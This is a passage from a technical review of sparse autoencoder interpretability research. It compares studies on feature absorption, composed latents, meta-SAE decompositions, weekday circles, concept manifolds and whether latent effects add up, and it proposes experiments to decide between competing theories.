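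Fitting each dictionary with the other would help show which is simpler, because the simpler one rebuilds the other with fewer terms and less error. The colours and shapes rebuild all nine composed latents exactly, with two terms each. In the other direction, the three blue latents together explain 75% of the squared length of "blue", and all nine composed latents explain only 83%, even with negative coefficients allowed. Neither group reports both fits, and their published figures aren't comparable, because the "transform" fit used about four times as many directions as the meta-SAE did, chosen from a far larger dictionary.

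### An experiment that could decide

The studies differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | Two text embedding models |
| What one vector represents | A token, in a middle layer | A whole text, at the output |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty for GPT-2 | Fixed number of active latents |
| L0 | About 35 to 44 | 32 to 128, rising with width |
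| Largest width | 98,304 (128 times the dimensions) | 131,072 (43 or 32 times the dimensions) |

Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary had at least three times as many latents per dimension as Peng and colleagues'. A small dictionary is therefore a less likely cause of the composed latents in GPT-2, although nobody knows how many features either model has. The low, nearly constant L0 and the L1 penalty are more plausible causes.

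To separate these causes, researchers could train SAEs on one layer of one language model, varying the width, L0 and type of sparsity independently, with several seeds for each setting. They would then follow known cases, such as the "short" latent that absorbs "starts with S". They would use a probe to find the inputs where the part is present, then check at each setting whether the part's own latent is active on those inputs. Activations are a better guide than directions here because the "greyhound" identity leaves a child's direction ambiguous.

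Peng and colleagues are right if the part's latent becomes active again as both width and L0 increase, while Leask and colleagues are right if it stays inactive in wide SAEs even at a high L0. The latent might also become active again only in SAEs without an L1 penalty, or at a higher L0 regardless of width. Either result would mean that dictionary size didn't cause the inactivity.

Chanin and colleagues have already measured part of this grid. In Gemma 2 2B, they found higher absorption rates in sparser SAEs, as Peng and colleagues would expect, but also in wider ones. Peng and colleagues' theory could still hold if even the widest of those SAEs was too small for parents to return. So far, the evidence that parents return comes only from text embeddings, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory inside language models next.

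## Do parts found in the weights behave as parts in the model?

Meta-SAEs and matching pursuit write a latent's direction as a sum of other directions, but the sum may not describe what happens when the model runs. If "German" is a part of the Einstein latent, the model should use that part when it predicts Einstein's nationality. We can't tell from the decoder weights whether it does.

### Two extremes

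Suvorikova and colleagues use two very small SAEs to prove that similarity of direction and similarity of activation don't constrain each other. In the first SAE, one latent is active when a feature's strength z is at most 2, and another is active when z is above 2. In the second, two perpendicular directions always have the same strength z.

| SAE | Activations at z = 1 | Activations at z = 3 | Cosine | Activation similarity |
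|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, divided by strength | 1 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two directions, always together | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 1 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly. In the second, a single latent for the sum of the two directions would also give perfect reconstruction. That latent's direction would be composed of two parts, but we could not confirm this from activations because neither part ever occurs alone.

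### Similarity of effects

Suvorikova and colleagues' third measure, causal similarity, compares the effects of removing each latent. If a(x) is the activation on input x, and F is everything the model does from there to its output, removing latent j changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the latent's activation and $d_j$ its direction. The causal similarity of latents j and k is

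$$s_{\text{caus}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}.$$

If F is linear, with matrix J, this splits into two factors:

$$s_{\text{caus}} = \rho \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k).$$

Here ρ is the activation similarity, and the cosine compares the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. A cosine's magnitude is at most 1, so the magnitude of causal similarity is at most ρ. For a real, nonlinear model, this is an approximation that improves as the removed contributions get smaller. If J also varies from input to input, a similar bound holds with a version of ρ that gives more weight to inputs where the latents have larger effects.

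The bound limits what causal similarity can reveal about composition. Suppose a "greyhound" latent has absorbed "dog", so the "dog" latent is inactive on greyhounds. The two latents are then never active together, so their causal similarity is 0, even though the greyhound latent now has the effect that the dog latent would have had. Comparing latents from two SAEs can help. If one SAE has an intact "dog" latent, and a tenth of that latent's total squared activation falls on greyhounds, then its activation similarity with the greyhound latent in the other SAE is √0.1, or about 0.32, in Suvorikova and colleagues' model of absorption.

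Two directions can also have opposite effects on the model when their cosine factor is close to 1. For example, if u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, the cosine between u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v is 0.98. If the later layers ignore u and respond only to v, these two directions have opposite effects.

The same problem affects a decomposition. If $d = \sum_j c_j m_j + r$, where r is the part of the direction that the decomposition misses, then in the linear case

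$$J d = \sum_j c_j\, J m_j + J r.$$

The effects of the parts add up, but we don't know how much of the total effect they account for. The GPT-2 meta-SAE left about 45% of the decoder directions' variance unexplained. The parts it found would account for all of the squared effect if the missing part of a typical direction had no effect on later layers, but only about 12% if later layers amplified the missing part threefold and left the rest unchanged.

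### Can a group of latents be split?

Coverage compares the activations of two latents at a time, while Engels and colleagues' reducibility test works on a whole group. They cluster an SAE's latents by decoder cosine similarity, reconstruct activations from one cluster at a time, and check whether the result splits into simpler features.

They measure two kinds of split. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between two perpendicular components a and b, over all rotations:

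$$S = \min I(a; b).$$

It is 0 if some rotation makes the components independent. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fits into a narrow band:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big),$$

where f is the reconstruction from the cluster and ε is 0.1. A high value means that one component is usually close to zero, as it would be if the group consisted of features that rarely occur together. A group is a good candidate for an irreducible feature if its separability index is high and its mixture index is low.

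Seven equally common points, evenly spaced on a circle, have a separability index of about 1.95 bits. Their mixture index is 2/7, because the narrow band used to compute it can contain two of the points but not three. Seven perpendicular directions, with one present at a time, have a mixture index of at least 6/7, because each direction is absent from 6/7 of the inputs.

Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents. The clusters for days of the week, months and years, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They computed the scores in planes of neighbouring principal components because searching all rotations in higher dimensions would be much harder.

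Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the weekday circle. On 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation's position on the circle to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, the plane they had found by clustering decoder directions worked nearly as well as one they had fitted to the task. This is good evidence that a structure found in SAE weights can affect the model's behavior.

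GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having the circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

### A circle or seven states?

If the circle is one two-dimensional feature, latents for individual days are pieces of it. If the model instead has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle, one latent per day may be the right description. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the circle is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" is shifted slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

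Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more directly, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the model's activations along it in equal steps. At an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. At a late layer, it changed more smoothly, which may explain why earlier steering experiments had suggested a continuous circle.

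They also looked for anything the model might represent between two days:

| What might lie between days | Result |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. |
| Uncertainty between two days | Moved the activation towards the centre, near one of the two days |
| Other contexts, from web text | Mostly moved all seven days together, leaving seven separate clusters |

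Moving halfway to the next day on the circle changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Changes of the same size along a direction for early and late times, outside the plane of the circle, shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours.

In the plane of an evenly spaced circle, the direction for Monday is the sum of the Sunday and Tuesday directions, each multiplied by about 0.80, so matching pursuit could return those two days as Monday's parts. But in the uncertainty experiment, when a prompt gave equal support to two days that were two apart, such as Sunday and Tuesday, the activations stayed near one or the other rather than gathering near the day in between. They also moved towards the centre of the circle, as expected if each day were an ordinary feature that is weaker when the model is less certain.

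Gupta and colleagues are cautious about the step-like pattern because the model's scores for weekday names account for much of it. Weekdays are also discrete, so colours or temperatures might behave differently.

### How separate features can make a circle

Gupta and colleagues point out that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements of features. A small calculation shows how this could happen with one-dimensional features. Suppose a model has seven perpendicular features, one for each day of the week. When the text mentions Monday, "Monday" has strength 1, "Sunday" and "Tuesday" each have strength 0.2, and the other four are absent. The same pattern holds for every day.

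The first two principal components of these activations arrange the seven days in a circle, in calendar order. That plane contains 56% of the variance, and four other dimensions contain the rest. In the plane alone, the days appear to form one irreducible feature, although they come from seven atomic ones.

Finding a circle therefore doesn't refute the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues. Measuring how much of the days' variation lies outside the plane would be a useful check, since a truly two-dimensional feature would leave almost none there. But a low figure wouldn't prove that the feature is two-dimensional, because the directions of separate features can also lie in one plane.

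### When latents tile a curved shape

A circle is one example of a concept manifold, a curve or surface along which a model might represent the values of a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. It can use a small, fixed group of latents that are active together and whose strengths give the position on the manifold. Or it can tile the manifold with many latents, each active in one region, like the latents for individual days.

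Bhalla and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, with several known manifolds in 128 dimensions and SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs came closest to using small, fixed groups when about four latents were active at a time. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared latents. When more were active, many of the latents active at each point were redundant, some responding to a narrow region and others to a broad one. They call this mixture dilution and report that SAEs for language models show it too.

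Tiles are easy to mistake for composed latents. In both cases, the latents' directions can be sparse sums of one another, and the latents tend not to be active together. To find the latents that belong to one manifold, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which tend not to be. It recovered the planted groups, but it would presumably also group the nine coloured-shape latents, since only one of those is active at a time.

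The reducibility test could distinguish the nine coloured shapes from points on a circle. The shapes vary in four dimensions, two for colour and two for shape. If colour and shape are independent in the data, some rotation separates them exactly, and the separability index is 0. No such rotation exists for points on a circle. Applying the test to the shapes would require a search in four dimensions, and the result would be less clear if colour and shape were correlated, for example if most squares were blue. The mutual information between them would then be above zero even if the model handled them separately. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and do not depend on what the model does with a feature.

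### Do the effects of latents add up?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of separate latents can be added together. For each prompt, they take the 16 latents with the highest activations at one position. They keep a random subset S of them and remove the others:

$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i\, d_i,$$

where h is the original activation and $z_i$ the activation of latent i. Everything else stays in place, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The model then runs to the end, and they record one number g(S), such as how strongly it prefers the correct verb form to the wrong one.

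They do this for 384 subsets. On 256 of them, they fit a sum of single effects,

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i,$$

and they test the fit on the other 128. The additivity residual is the squared error on those subsets divided by the variance of g. It is 0 if the effects add up perfectly.

Consider again the neuron that outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, where "blue" and "square" each supply an input of 1:

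| Latents kept | Output | Best sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.125 |
| "Blue" | 0 | 0.125 |
| "Square" | 0 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The residual is one third, even though neither latent has any effect without the other. So a residual of a few per cent doesn't rule out strong interactions between some pairs.

Ma and colleagues measured six behaviours in each of three models: Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The median residual ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across these 18 settings. To see whether the choice of latents mattered, they also rotated the 16 contributions. Each rotated contribution is a mixture of the original ones, but together they span the same space and have the same sum. The latents had a lower median residual than the rotations in all 18 settings, though sometimes only just:

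| Model and behaviour | Residual for latents | Residual for rotations | Prompts where latents beat the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject–verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, copying a name | 0.0410 | 0.0833 | 98% |
| Gemma, identifying an indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

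The gap may partly reflect how uneven the contributions are in size. If one latent has a much larger effect than the others, most of the variance comes from switching it on or off, and a sum can always fit a single on-off effect. Rotation spreads that latent over many contributions, so any nonlinear response to it appears as an interaction between them. Rotations that kept the sizes equally uneven would be a fairer comparison.

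Ma and colleagues then added a term for every pair of latents. This raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.978 to 0.996, with improvements in all 18 settings. Adding the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms did not help as much.

The gain was larger when they added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. A model with only single effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and including pairs reduced this to 39%. But the results varied by subject, and in four of the 14 subjects the pairwise model was slightly worse at ranking combinations.

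The effects of smaller interventions were also closer to additive. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected if the model is roughly linear over short distances.

Latents can have a low residual without being atomic. In the neuron example, separate latents for "blue" and "square" have a residual of one third, while a single latent for "blue square" has a residual of 0 because it can only be present or absent. A composed latent hides the interaction between its parts, so a dictionary with more composed latents could look more additive. The experiment tests whether latents combine with one another, not whether one latent equals the sum of its proposed parts.

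### What happens to "shovel" in "yellow shovel"

Another test combines inputs instead of latents. Bolik and colleagues found that adding "yellow" turns off some of the latents active on "shovel". They built 200 sequences with up to five adjectives before a noun and compared the latents active on the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the bare noun were inactive in the longer phrase, and the share rose with each adjective.

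About 60% of the latents missing in middle layers were active when the researchers applied the same SAE to earlier layers. For most of these, the encoder's score on the noun was close to the activation threshold. The model may represent "shovel" in an early layer, use that representation, and then replace it with another.

Absorption, where a specific latent (such as one for yellow tools) fires in place of a general one, could also explain part of the loss. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which have less absorption, showed broadly the same pattern. But the scores near the threshold are not evidence against absorption, because an encoder only needs to lower a parent latent's score to the threshold to turn it off.

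To tell whether the SAE or the model is responsible, one could train a probe for "shovel" on many phrases and apply it to "yellow shovel". If the probe still detects a shovel where the latents don't, the SAE is encoding the shovel differently, possibly with a composed latent. If the probe fails too, the model probably represents the two phrases differently, and the missing latents provide little evidence about composition.

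### The replacement test

A direct test would take one latent and replace its contribution with the proposed decomposition. If the latent has activation z and direction d, the new activation is

$$h' = h - z\,d + z \sum_j c_j\, m_j.$$

The researcher then runs the model three times: with the original activation, with the replacement, and with the latent removed. If D measures the difference between two outputs, the score is

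$$R = 1 - \frac{D(\text{original}, \text{replaced})}{D(\text{original}, \text{removed})}.$$

A score of 1 means that the decomposition does everything the latent did, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing.

The score needs a baseline. Suppose a decomposition explains 55% of the squared length of d, as the GPT-2 meta-SAE did on average. If the model were equally sensitive to all directions and D grew with the square of the change, any such decomposition would score 0.55. But models are usually less sensitive to random directions than to ones they use, so replacing d with a version that has an equally large random error could score much higher. A decomposition should score higher than this random-error control before we conclude that it has kept the parts of d that the model uses.

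Even a perfect score would not identify the parts. If the sum is exact, the replacement leaves the activation unchanged, so R is 1. "Blue square" minus "square" is a perfect replacement for "blue", and 0.80 Sunday plus 0.80 Tuesday is a perfect replacement for Monday in the plane of the circle. The replacement test measures whether the remainder of the direction, which the sum leaves out, matters, so it is most useful when that remainder is large.

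To test the parts themselves, a researcher would have to remove them one at a time. Removing "German" from the Einstein latent should change the nationality the model predicts for Einstein, but not the field. It should also have a similar effect for other German scientists. If it doesn't, "German" isn't the same part in each case. Einstein's six meta-latents have only 64 subsets, so a researcher could test them all and use Ma and colleagues' fit to check whether the effects are additive.

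No published study appears to have run the replacement test on decompositions from a meta-SAE or matching pursuit. In a related experiment on cities, Bussmann, Pearce and Leask swapped some of Tokyo's meta-latents for Paris's, but they did not replace a latent with the sum of its own parts.

The best evidence for a single part comes from the "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 2B. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from it, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's preference for S. They had found that direction with a separate probe, and the behaviour they measured was specific to that direction. The meta-latents of the Einstein latent would allow a similar test, because several of their labels predict a particular behaviour. "German" should affect what the model says about his nationality, "scientists" his profession, and "words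 starting with E" the first letter of his surname.
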